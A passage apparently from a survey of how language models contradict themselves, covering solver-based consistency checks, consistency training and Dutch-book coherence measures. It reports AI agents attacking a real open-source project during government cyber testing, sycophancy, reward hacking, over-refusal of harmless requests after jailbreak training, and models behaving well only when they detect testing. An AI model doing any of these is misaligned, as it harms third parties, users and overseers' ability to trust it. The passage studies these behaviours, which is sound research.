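The bets contradict the estimates even if the models treated the market price as evidence, unless they had some reason to raise their estimates above that price. A sensible forecaster who believed 60% and then saw a price of 75% might move towards 75%, or all the way to it. But buying "yes" at that price offers an expected profit only to someone who believes the probability is higher than 75%.

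Even so, whether a model appears consistent can depend on how researchers measure its beliefs. Pal and colleagues also told models that their answers were wrong and checked whether they kept their confident answers more often than their uncertain ones. A score of 1 means perfect consistency, and −1 means the reverse pattern. On a set of short factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.64 when the team measured confidence by repeated sampling, and −0.89 when they used token probabilities.

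### Preferences that don't affect effort

A model might be expected to work harder for an outcome it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first fitted utilities to each model's forced choices, and these correctly predicted 94.4% of further choices. They then asked each model for an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving the lives of 1,000 people from a named country, if the model's entry won.

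Each task came in two versions, one promising an outcome the model ranked high and the other promising one it ranked low. Three model judges compared the two texts without seeing the promises. Over 8,400 pairs, the judges chose the text written for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, excluding ties, which is indistinguishable from chance. The result did not depend on how far apart the two outcomes were in utility, and the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake.

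Other changes to the prompt did affect quality:

| Comparison | Share of wins for the first text |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal to make a strong effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models could therefore have written better, and the judges could recognise better work. The models also wrote worse when the sponsor's cause was harmful, so they did not simply ignore the sponsor.

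This gap between preferences and behaviour is not clearly a contradiction. An agent can prefer one charity to another and still do a writing job equally well for both, as a professional translator is supposed to. But the result does undermine the inference that a model with a neat utility function has a goal that drives its behaviour. That inference may hold for other kinds of behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which a model's preferences predicted its donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

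*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions about themselves with their behaviour. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did, scoring 0.35 against 0.24. Answers about capable AI agents in general predicted behaviour about as well as answers about the model itself. When a model describes itself incorrectly, it may therefore have been repeating general knowledge about AI systems rather than reporting a value it later abandoned.

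### A model that rejects its own work

Many automated systems use the same model to produce something and then check it. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) measured whether a model applies a concept the same way in both roles. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 491 concepts such as Bayes' rule and drug interactions.

In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then answers it. In another, it gives an example of a concept and lists the example's attributes, then judges whether the example has them. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the six-yard line on a football pitch as clearly marked, frequently observed and strategically important. When asked to check, it said the line did not have all of these attributes.

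These are contradictions in a fairly strict sense, because the model makes incompatible judgements about the same text. Ordinary variation between runs accounts for some of them. When Mancoridis and Hitzig reran 200 tests five times each, on average 92.3% of a test's runs gave its most common result. They also corrected the scores for chance, so that 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The average corrected score was 0.89 when models checked their own examples of a concept, but 0.40 on the "none of the above" test.

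Choosing the most consistent model for a system that checks its own work makes the checks more predictable, but that model may also make more mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that more consistent models reproduced more of the errors in a collection of medical errors that doctors had confirmed. Their estimate implies that, among models with equal scores on medical exam questions, a perfectly consistent model would have about three times the odds of reproducing an error as a model with chance-level consistency.

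The finding is suggestive at best, because it depends on differences among only ten models, and within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict errors on that concept. The scoring may also explain part of the finding. A model counts as consistent if it approves what it produced earlier, so a model that approves almost anything will score well. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated this tendency to approve from a stable grasp of concepts.

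One of their tests supports the same conclusion. In it, a model gives a correct answer with an incomplete explanation and then evaluates that answer. Leaving this test out considerably weakened the link with medical errors. Several of the confirmed errors in triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, are similar in that the advice is broadly right but omits a safety warning. A model that rates answers with such omissions as acceptable will be consistent but still unsafe.

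### When the action is real

Dunton (August 2026) reported in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that AI agents had attacked a real open-source software project during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The problems arose in tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in configurations neither company sold.

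The incident shows a contradiction only if the same models would condemn such an attack when asked about it. Even a model that called the attack harmful might not be contradicting itself, because an agent can sincerely believe that an action is harmful and still do it if it cares more about finishing the task. But if the model also said that nobody should carry out the attack, no single agent could sincerely endorse both the advice and the action. The change of context wouldn't justify the difference, because the attack is equally harmful whether the model is answering a question about it or carrying out a task. Comparing only the model's answers would miss this conflict, because one side of it is an action.

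## How can explicit logical rules find a contradiction among several answers?

A logical rule excludes certain combinations of answers, so a program that applies it can detect a contradiction without knowing which answers are true. Comparing only two answers at a time can miss a contradiction, as Macaw's answers about the magpie showed. Suppose a model tells one user that Ann is older than Ben, another that Ben is older than Cara, and a third that Cara is older than Ann. Any two of these answers can be true together, but if all three were true, Ann would be older than herself.

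Checking answers three at a time can miss a contradiction that involves more than three answers. Suppose ten people stand in a circle and a model's ten answers are that each person is older than the next. These answers contradict each other, but any nine of them can be true together, so a reliable check has to test the whole set at once.

### Checking a whole set with a solver

*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) uses a solver to find contradictions among a model's answers. A solver is a program that checks whether a list of formal statements can all be true. The model receives a "case file", which is a set of premises in ordinary language, and several related questions. For each question, it answers that the premises entail a statement, that they contradict it, or that its truth is unknown.

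After each answer, the model translates its commitment into formal language. If it answered that the premises entail "Ann is older than Ben", the commitment is a > b, where a and b are their ages. If it answered that the premises contradict the statement, the commitment is the negation of a > b, and if it answered "unknown", there is no commitment.

The solver adds the new commitment to the premises and earlier commitments, then searches for values that satisfy them all. With a > b and b > c, the ages 40, 30 and 20 work. Once c > a is added, no ages work. The solver then identifies a group of commitments that cannot all be true. Given eight answers, it might return only the three about Ann, Ben and Cara.

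To repair the set, the model uses the conflicting commitments to propose a revision. It can change its latest answer, weaken the formal version of that answer, or withdraw an earlier one. The solver then tests the result. If several revisions work, the method selects the one that withdraws the fewest earlier answers. Ties go first to a revision that keeps the latest answer, then to the one with the simplest formula. After two failed attempts, the latest answer becomes "unknown".

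If the premises are consistent and the translation is accurate, a contradiction found this way proves that at least one answer is wrong. Correct answers only state what follows from the premises, so they can't conflict. But the repair may leave wrong answers unchanged. For example, if the premises give no ages, the correct answer to all three questions is "unknown", but changing only the last answer removes the contradiction and leaves two unfounded answers in place.

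The treatment of "unknown" also hides some conflicts. Suppose the premises state that everyone on the team has a badge. A model answers that the premises entail that Ann is on the team, but that it is unknown whether she has a badge. These answers conflict, because if the premises entail that she is on the team, they also entail that she has a badge. The solver detects no contradiction, since the "unknown" answer adds no commitment.

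### Results on 390 case files

Salla and colleagues built 390 case files in four domains: 120 about relations between things, 100 about timing and scheduling, 80 about policies and rules, and 90 that leave out information needed for a firm answer. These yielded 2,450 sets of about five questions each.

Their main measure is the share of question sets in which the final answers and the premises can all be true. They also report how many commitments would have to change to restore consistency, how often a new answer creates a contradiction, and the accuracy of the individual answers. The results for DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, were:

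| Method | Accuracy | Consistent sets | Commitments to change | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 0.80 | 0.56 | 1.9 | 1.00 |
| Written reasoning first | 0.84 | 0.60 | 1.7 | 1.16 |
| Majority vote over 20 samples | 0.86 | 0.63 | 1.6 | 2.75 |
| Solver check | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.6 | 1.30 |
| Solver check and repair | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.3 | 1.55 |

Four out of five direct answers were correct, but only 56% of the sets were consistent. Checking and repairing the answers raised the share of consistent sets to 94%, while accuracy changed little. On average, across the five models tested with every method, the share of consistent sets rose from 52% to 91% and accuracy rose from 77% to 81%.

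Part of the rise is built in, because the method revises answers until they pass the same kind of test used to measure them. A model could also pass by answering "unknown" to everything, but "unknown" answers stayed between 16% and 19% of the total in the models for which Salla and colleagues report the figure. Accuracy did not fall, which is more informative than the rise itself. Most of the gain came from detecting the conflict. Replacing a conflicting answer with "unknown" raised the average share to 0.84, and letting the model see the conflict and revise its answers added another 0.07.

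The paper gives two different accounts of how its correct-answer labels were checked. In one passage, solvers verified all of them, while in another, solvers checked 50 of the 390 case files and the other 340 relied on agreement among three human annotators. The annotators matched the solver in all 50, so the labels are probably mostly right. Any errors would affect the accuracy figures but not the share of consistent sets, which doesn't depend on the labels. The sample may also be only about 39 files, because Salla and colleagues set aside a tenth of the case files for testing and the results may come from that tenth alone.

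### Majority voting can create a contradiction

Self-consistency voting improved consistency little in these results because it treats each question separately. Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) for models that reason in steps, and it made the four models they tested considerably more accurate on every task.

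Voting can even produce a contradiction that none of the samples contains. Let p be "the shop opens on Saturday" and q be "the shop opens on Sunday", and suppose three samples answer as follows:

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | true | true | true |
| Sample 2 | true | false | false |
| Sample 3 | false | true | false |
| Majority | true | true | false |

Each sample is consistent, but according to the majority the shop opens on Saturday, opens on Sunday, and does not open on both days. Political theorists call this problem, which also arises in committee votes, the discursive dilemma. A pairwise check would miss the contradiction, because any two of the majority answers can be true together.

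Salla and colleagues suggest discarding any sample that conflicts with the answers already chosen, then voting among the rest. This guarantees a consistent result if at least one sample remains for each question, but the result can depend on the order of the questions. If the program settles the individual statements p and q first, both come out true, so "p and q" must be true. If it starts with "p and q", the majority vote makes that false. The vote on p then makes p true, so q must be false.

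### Scoring links between pairs

Earlier systems relied on relations between pairs of statements. BeliefBank (2021) gave a language model a memory of its previous answers and used a solver to revise those that clashed. ConCoRD (2022) used an entailment classifier, a small model that predicts whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. ConCoRD then chose the most compatible combination of candidate answers. Internal coherence maximization, a later method for labelling data without human input, also uses a pairwise rule. None of these methods can represent the conflict about Ann, Ben and Cara without a rule that covers all three answers.

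Entailment classifiers also make mistakes on simple pairs of statements. Huntsman and Thomas (2025), in *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference*, tested one on short statements about whether different things had a certain property. It wrongly found a contradiction between two statements equivalent to "the kitchen is not hot" and "the bedroom is not hot". It made no mistakes when they rewrote the statements in formal logic, though this was a small preliminary test.

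Huntsman and Thomas use coherence graphs, which come from cognitive science and can rate a set of statements as partly coherent. A support link joins two related statements that are compatible, and a conflict link joins two related statements that are not. One then sorts the statements into an accepted group and a rejected group. A support link counts if its statements are in the same group, and a conflict link counts if they are in different groups. The score is the number of links that count, or their total weight if some links are stronger than others.

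One of their examples has five statements:

- A: The living room is hot.
- B: The living room is cold and the kitchen is cold.
- C: The kitchen is bright.
- D: The kitchen is hot and the bedroom is hot.
- E: The living room is bright and the bedroom is cold.

The table below compares two ways of sorting them.

| Link | Kind | Accept B, C, E | Accept A, B, C, E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–E | support | no | yes |
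| B–C | support | yes | yes |
| B–E | support | yes | yes |
| C–D | support | no | no |
| A–B | conflict | yes | no |
| B–D | conflict | yes | yes |
| D–E | conflict | yes | yes |
| Links that count | | 5 | 5 |

Both choices reach the highest possible score, five, but accepting A, B, C and E means accepting that the living room is both hot and cold. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee consistency, unless the conflict links are weighted heavily enough to outweigh the support links. Accepting all three statements about Ann, Ben and Cara would even satisfy every link, because each pair is compatible and all three links would be support links.

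Huntsman and Thomas acknowledge that pairwise links don't naturally relate three or more statements. They outline an extension that rates larger groups, but leave its practical use to future work. They also tested whether language models could draw the graph from a list of 5 to 23 statements. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, scored about 0.90 out of 1 when the graph had few links and 0.69 when it had many. Newer models may do better, but the number of possible links grows roughly with the square of the number of statements.

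### Turning a rule into a training objective

Pres and colleagues put all these rules into one general form. If a relation R holds between some questions, a relation S must hold between their answers. A function φ scores the result:

φ = 1[R(questions) → S(answers)] − 1

The bracketed term is 1 if the rule is satisfied and 0 if it is broken, so φ is 0 for a consistent set and −1 for an inconsistent one. For Ann, Ben and Cara, R holds if the questions form a circle, and S holds unless all three answers are yes. So the same form covers contradictions among any number of answers.

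Many rules are invariances, which require the answer to stay the same when the question changes in a way that shouldn't matter. If f(x) is the model's answer to question x, and g changes the question, then f(g(x)) = f(x). Adding the user's opinion to a factual question is a change of this kind. Other rules are equivariances, which require the answer to change in a particular way:

f(g(x)) = g′(f(x))

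If g negates the question, g′ turns yes into no and no into yes. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) applies this rule while the model is answering. If a claim is true, its negation must be false, and if one is unknown, so is the other. The rule improved the results of both models tested, mainly by recovering definite answers where the models had replied "unknown". Questions that the premises leave open still need care, because "unknown" is the correct answer to them.

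A slightly wrong rule can penalise correct answers. In an example from Pres and colleagues, R holds when two statements contradict each other, and S holds when the answers to them also contradict each other. This works in their case because the model has just learned that one of the statements is true. But two contradictory statements can both be false. If a sample is copper, "this sample is iron" and "this sample is wood" are both false, and a rule φ that required opposite answers would mark two correct answers as inconsistent.

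To use φ in training, a developer can add its average value to the usual objective:

maximise L + λ · average φ

Here L measures how well the model does on individual questions, and λ sets how much consistency matters. If the model breaks the rule on 20% of related pairs, the average of φ is −0.2, and a λ of 0.5 subtracts 0.1 from the total. Without L, a model could score well by giving the same empty reply to everything, which would satisfy many rules. Developers can also have the model answer groups of questions, keep only the consistent groups, and train it on those. Pres and colleagues describe this as the most common way to move a model towards the nearest consistent set of answers.

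### What consistency training has changed

The best-tested rule is that a model should respond the same way with and without an irrelevant addition to the prompt. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues used two methods to train Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and several smaller models to follow this rule. Output training teaches the model to give the response it gave without the addition. Activation training brings the model's internal activations closer to those for the original prompt. Both methods reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, by similar amounts.

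Output training worked better against jailbreaks, prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. On one test, it cut their success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. The model also became less willing to answer harmless requests that looked harmful. Averaged over two tests of each kind, the model with output training complied with 5.7% of jailbreaks and answered 75.5% of such harmless requests. With activation training, the figures were 38.1% and 88.3%.

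The method copies the model's response to the original prompt, so it works only if that response is good. For the jailbreak training, Irpan and colleagues kept only prompts that the model originally refused, because the others might have taught it to be consistently unsafe. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested what happens when the original behaviour is bad by applying seven consistency methods to 108 models with deliberately induced faults. Sycophancy fell in only 25% of the runs on sycophantic models, and activation training raised it by an average of 18.8 percentage points.

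The same method reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, by 55.2 points. Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy persists because it is a stable habit, whereas reward hacking takes many forms and is easily disrupted. In their control experiment, however, training models on their own ordinary answers, without selecting for consistency, reduced reward hacking about as often as the methods that select or revise answers, and it did not increase sycophancy. Consistency may therefore have caused the increase in sycophancy but not much of the reduction in reward hacking.

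Africa and Mani compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 and found that consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base versions but barely changed it in the instruction-tuned ones.

Training that makes a model resist wrong suggestions may not improve its judgement. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four methods on two small models, using hints such as "I believe the answer is B". Before training, the models followed both correct and incorrect hints on more than half of the questions they got wrong without a hint. Training reduced the influence of both kinds of hint on these questions by about the same amount.

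This satisfies the rule, since a model that ignores every hint gives the same answer with and without one. Whether ignoring a hint is a fault depends on its source, because a stranger's guess is weak evidence but an expert's opinion may be a good reason to reconsider. The models had also not fully learned to ignore hints. All the training hints came at the start of the prompt, and when Gupta and colleagues moved the hint to the end, activation training and a related method that works on the model's attention removed less than a tenth of the tendency to follow wrong hints.

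### Objections to training for consistency

Pres and colleagues' framework still requires somebody to choose φ and find related questions, so one objection is that it only moves the difficulty elsewhere. They respond that judging whether two answers agree is usually easier than writing a good answer, so language models can do much of the checking. That is plausible for factual questions but less so for hints, where deciding whether the answer should change requires knowing how much weight the hint deserves.

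They also accept that a model might avoid contradictions by becoming vague. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, when they trained the open model Qwen3-14B to treat matching left-wing and right-wing topics alike. Rewarding only balance pushes a model towards hedging and refusal, while rewarding only helpfulness pushes it to adopt whatever stance the prompt requests.

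Combining the two rewards raised the model's score for balanced treatment from 20.9% to 61.5% and for helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% and 76.3%. Phan and colleagues call the second score "Helpfulness Consistency", but the judge rates each response separately, so the score measures average helpfulness and could miss a difference between the two sides. The results still support Pres and colleagues' recommendation to train for consistency and usefulness together.

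Another concern is rigidity, since some tasks require a model to adapt to its context. Pres and colleagues call this an open empirical question, but argue that a more predictable model might be worth some loss of accuracy in high-stakes work. They also concede that larger general-purpose models have often made hand-built structure in neural networks unnecessary. They reply that φ constrains the model's behaviour without changing its architecture.

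The most speculative objection is that strong pressure for consistency could lead a model to form a stable representation of itself. Pres and colleagues explain in their appendix on conceptual objections that such a model might recognise when someone is testing it and behave well only then. They reply that a model whose descriptions of itself match its behaviour should be easier to oversee, and that tests for deception remain essential. This reply is convincing only if the training covers situations where the model believes nobody is watching, because otherwise a model that behaves well only under observation would satisfy every rule.

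### Writing the rules and translating the answers

All these methods depend on somebody supplying the rules, which is easiest when the facts are already organised. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) generates tests automatically from knowledge graphs, databases that record how things are related. For example, if a golden retriever is a dog and every dog is a mammal, then a golden retriever must be a mammal. Other rules cover negation and categories that exclude each other.

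Explicit rules can show which kind of reasoning fails, even when the overall score improves. In Gu and Chen's tests, extended reasoning raised the share of question families that GPT-5.4-mini answered entirely correctly from 60.3% to 85.4%, but its score on rewritten statements about quantities such as "all" and "some" fell from 90.0% to 70.0%.

People also make mistakes when they write the rules. Huntsman and Thomas re-examined a coherence graph that a researcher had drawn by hand in 1992. It concerned the American warship *Vincennes*, whose captain had to decide in 1988 whether an approaching aircraft was an Iranian fighter or an airliner. ChatGPT 4 and the researcher gave sharply different ratings to the pair "Track 4131 was an F-14" and "Track 4131 was taking off". Huntsman and Thomas sided with ChatGPT, because an F-14 can take off.

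Translation into formal language introduces further errors, and even negating a sentence can go wrong. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) uses negations supplied with its dataset because automatic editing of the text can produce double negatives or negate the wrong part. For example, the negation of "every door is locked" is "some door is not locked", not "every door is unlocked".

In Salla and colleagues' manual check, the model translated its answers correctly about 92% of the time. If that rate applies to each answer and errors are independent, about two thirds of five-answer sets would contain no translation error. Salla and colleagues report that every failure they found made the system fall back on "unknown", which prevents false alarms but can also hide a real contradiction. A mistranslation that still makes logical sense could go unnoticed, because the solver has no access to the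 original answer's meaning.

Finding contradictions in ordinary conversation requires more background knowledge than a case file provides. A solver will find no conflict between the two replies about MSG unless somebody adds a rule that totally safe foods need no limit. That rule is doubtful, since too much of almost any food is harmful. Advice is even harder to check because "call an ambulance" and "wait until morning" are instructions, which have no truth value. Somebody would first have to restate them as claims about what the user should do.

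Pres and colleagues mention that φ can be the probability that a language model assigns to one answer when the prompt contains the others, which avoids the need to write a rule. The model then supplies the background knowledge, but its probability reflects everything it has learned about which answers tend to occur together, not only which can be true together.

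## How is inconsistency measured when the answers are probabilities?

Suppose a model gives one user a 0.7 chance of rain tomorrow and gives another a 0.5 chance of no rain. Exactly one of the two will happen, so the probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2. A logical solver would not find this contradiction. Because the answers are numbers, one can measure how badly they conflict.

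### What coherence requires

Coherent probabilities, those that a single distribution could produce, follow these rules for any events A and B:

- P(A) + P(not A) = 1
- P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), so "A and B" is never more probable than A or than B
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Checking only pairs of probabilities can also miss a conflict. Suppose a model gives 0.8 for a warm day, 0.7 for a rainy day and 0.4 for a day that is both. Any two of these numbers are coherent. But by the third rule, the chance of a day that is warm or rainy would be 0.8 + 0.7 − 0.4 = 1.1, which is impossible.

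Hess and Levine (2024) describe coherence geometrically in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*. A day can be warm and rainy, only warm, only rainy, or neither. Each outcome is a point whose coordinates show whether "warm", "rainy" and "warm and rainy" are true (1) or false (0): (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). A coherent forecast is an average of these four points, weighted by the probability of each outcome. The coherent forecasts therefore fill a tetrahedron whose corners are the four points, and the forecast (0.8, 0.7, 0.4) lies just outside it.

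### A bet that loses whatever happens

A bettor can exploit incoherent probabilities by treating them as prices. Suppose the model will pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. A bettor who sells the model both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out a dollar, since exactly one ticket wins. The model loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. If its two probabilities added up to less than 1, the bettor would buy both tickets from the model instead.

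Such a set of bets is a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a Dutch book exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent. The idea goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, philosophers still debate what Ramsey meant to show and whether the argument proves that beliefs should obey the rules of probability. Stating a probability also differs from offering a bet, and models often bet against their own estimates. The size of the loss can still measure inconsistency when nobody places a bet.

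### Distance to the nearest coherent answers

Hess and Levine measure incoherence as the smallest distance between the stated probabilities and any coherent set. In the rain example, a coherent pair has the form p and 1 − p, and the sum of the squared changes is

(p − 0.7)² + ((1 − p) − 0.5)²

This sum is smallest when p is 0.6, so the nearest coherent pair is 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for no rain. Each number moves by 0.1, so the squared changes add up to 0.02. Hess and Levine double the squares, so that the incoherence of an event and its complement is the square of the difference between their total probability and 1. Here that is (0.7 + 0.5 − 1)², or 0.04.

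The main alternative is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a stated probability q and a candidate replacement p, it is

p ln(p / q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

This is the extra surprise that someone who believes q should expect if the true probability is p. Adding it up over both answers makes the nearest pair about 0.604 and 0.396, and the incoherence about 0.043. The two measures nearly agree here, but they diverge when a probability is close to 0 or 1:

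| Stated for rain and no rain | Squared measure | KL measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.043 |
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.057 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | infinite |

The totals in the second and third rows both differ from 1 by 0.1, so the squared measure gives them the same score. The KL measure gives the third row a score almost six times as high, because a small change to a probability near 0 can multiply the odds several times over. This is useful if the difference between a 1% and a 3% risk matters, but one overconfident answer can dominate the score of a whole set.

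The choice of measure also affects how to reconcile different answers to the same question. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.5 in one conversation and 0.9 in another, the squared measure gives the average, 0.7. The KL measure gives the geometric mean of the odds, which are 1 to 1 and 9 to 1. That is 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75.

### A coherent forecast that always scores better

Incoherence also makes forecasts less accurate than they could be. Predd, Osherson and colleagues proved in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) that for any incoherent set of forecasts, there is a coherent set that scores better however events turn out. The theorem holds for every continuous scoring rule that is proper, meaning that forecasters expect the lowest penalty if they report what they actually believe.

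The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The score is proper, meaning that forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. For example, a forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.2425 for reporting 0.65. The table below shows the total Brier penalties for three pairs of forecasts.

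| Forecast for rain and no rain | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 1.62 | 0.02 |

The coherent pair, 0.6 and 0.4, scores 0.02 better than the original pair, 0.7 and 0.5, whichever outcome occurs. The two possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts lie on the line between them. Moving from (0.7, 0.5) to the nearest point on that line, (0.6, 0.4), brings the forecast closer to both outcomes.

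An improper rule can break the guarantee. If the penalty were the plain difference instead of its square, the first two pairs would get the same scores, 0.8 in rain and 1.2 in dry weather. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) examines which rules support the theorem.

A coherent forecast can still be inaccurate. Forecasting 0.1 for rain and 0.9 for no rain is coherent, but if it rains, the penalty is almost five times that of the incoherent pair. Predd and colleagues also proved that no coherent forecast has a lower penalty than another in every outcome, so choosing between 0.6 and 0.1 for rain requires evidence about the weather.

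### Checking forecasts before the outcome is known

Coherence is a useful test of forecasters because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used it to evaluate models whose predictions might not resolve for years. They took questions from prediction markets and news articles, had GPT-4o write logically related questions, and asked each forecaster every question separately. Their ten checks covered negation, rewording, logical consequence, conjunction, conditional probability and similar relations.

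They scored violations by the profit a trader could guarantee against a market maker who uses the forecasts as prices. The market maker's payments follow a logarithmic rule, which gives the rain example a score of about 0.043, the same as the KL measure. A set of forecasts failed if it scored at least 0.01, which is roughly the score for assigning a probability of 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its complement.

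OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of the negation checks on market questions and 56% of the rewording checks. The similar rates suggest that most of the negation failures came from unstable estimates rather than difficulty with the word "not".

Paleka and colleagues then compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score on questions whose outcomes were known. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. The last row of the table gives the correlation for the forecasters' error rate on the general-knowledge test MMLU.

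| Measure | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability check | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation check | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| MMLU error rate | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The combined checks predicted accuracy only slightly better than MMLU did, so general ability may explain much of the correlation. The conditional check did much better, possibly because it is harder to pass by accident. A forecaster that answers 0.5 to everything passes the negation check, but it fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. But the comparison covers only a small group of forecasters, so the ranking of the checks is uncertain.

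Paleka and colleagues built a system that asked GPT-4o-mini related questions, adjusted its forecasts to make them consistent with each other, and returned the adjusted forecast for the original question. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but it did not reliably improve their consistency on other checks or their accuracy.

This is compatible with the theorem, which guarantees a lower total penalty for the set but not a lower penalty for each forecast. If it rains, lowering the chance of rain from 0.7 to 0.6 raises that forecast's penalty from 0.09 to 0.16. The total falls only because the penalty for the no-rain forecast drops by more. The guarantee therefore does not apply to a system that returns just one forecast from the set.

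### Newer models and the effect of asking separately

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested whole sets of forecasts at once. They gave 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and versions of GPT-5.6, the recent returns of an unnamed stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. Four basic ranges and their combinations made 14 questions, each asked in a separate conversation. A program then found the set of bets with the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked. In the rain example, that profit is 0.10 because the 20-cent gain requires two one-dollar bets.

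In one case a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges and 0.8167 to the combined range, although the first two sum to 0.7833. Average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but the models' rankings by profit and by accuracy largely agreed (a rank correlation of 0.91). Some of that agreement may come from leaked answers. Several models had training data from after the test period, and a model that reproduced the stocks' actual movements from its training data would be both accurate and coherent.

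In further experiments on GPT-OSS-120B, repeating the questions and averaging the answers reduced the incoherence only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs. Asking all 14 questions in one conversation removed almost all of it, which indicates that most of the incoherence came from answering the questions separately.

Irrelevant remarks in the prompt made the answers less coherent. Andrews and Sarkar added notes such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", and the most harmful ones raised the profit about tenfold. Useful information had mixed effects. Naming the company and adding a news headline increased incoherence, while adding a count of past returns in each range reduced it.

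*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a study of forecasts on prediction markets, was more favourable, concluding that most models reliably understand mutually exclusive and nested events. Both findings can be right, because a model may understand that two ranges make up a third and still give probabilities that don't add up when asked about each range in a separate conversation.

### Well calibrated but incoherent

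Developers judge a model's confidence by its calibration more often than by its consistency. A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that this is a weak requirement. A model that is right on 40% of questions and always reports 40% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it would also give 40% to each of three mutually exclusive answers, for an impossible total of 120%.

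Their set of tests, CoherenceBench, presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, checks the probability rules directly. One test compares two-step questions, such as "Where was the director of this film born?", with easier versions that name the director. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each question and took the share that agreed as the model's confidence. A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters was less confident about the easier version on 31% of the questions. Rates for five other models ranged from 14% to 40%, on smaller samples.

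The 31% probably overstates the incoherence. With only 16 samples, two equally confident sets of answers will often differ by chance. Naming the director also gives the model new information, which can reasonably lower its confidence. If a model wrongly attributes the film to a famous Spaniard, it will confidently answer "Spain", and it should become less confident when told the director was someone obscure.

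Another CoherenceBench test gives clearer evidence. When the same Qwen model stated a probability for each of its sampled answers, the total over the different answers to a question differed from 1 by about 5 on average. The model gave several incompatible answers a confidence close to 1. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* proposes correcting this kind of overconfidence by having the model rate several rival answers and dividing each rating by their total. In the rain example, this would change 0.7 and 0.5 to about 0.58 and 0.42.

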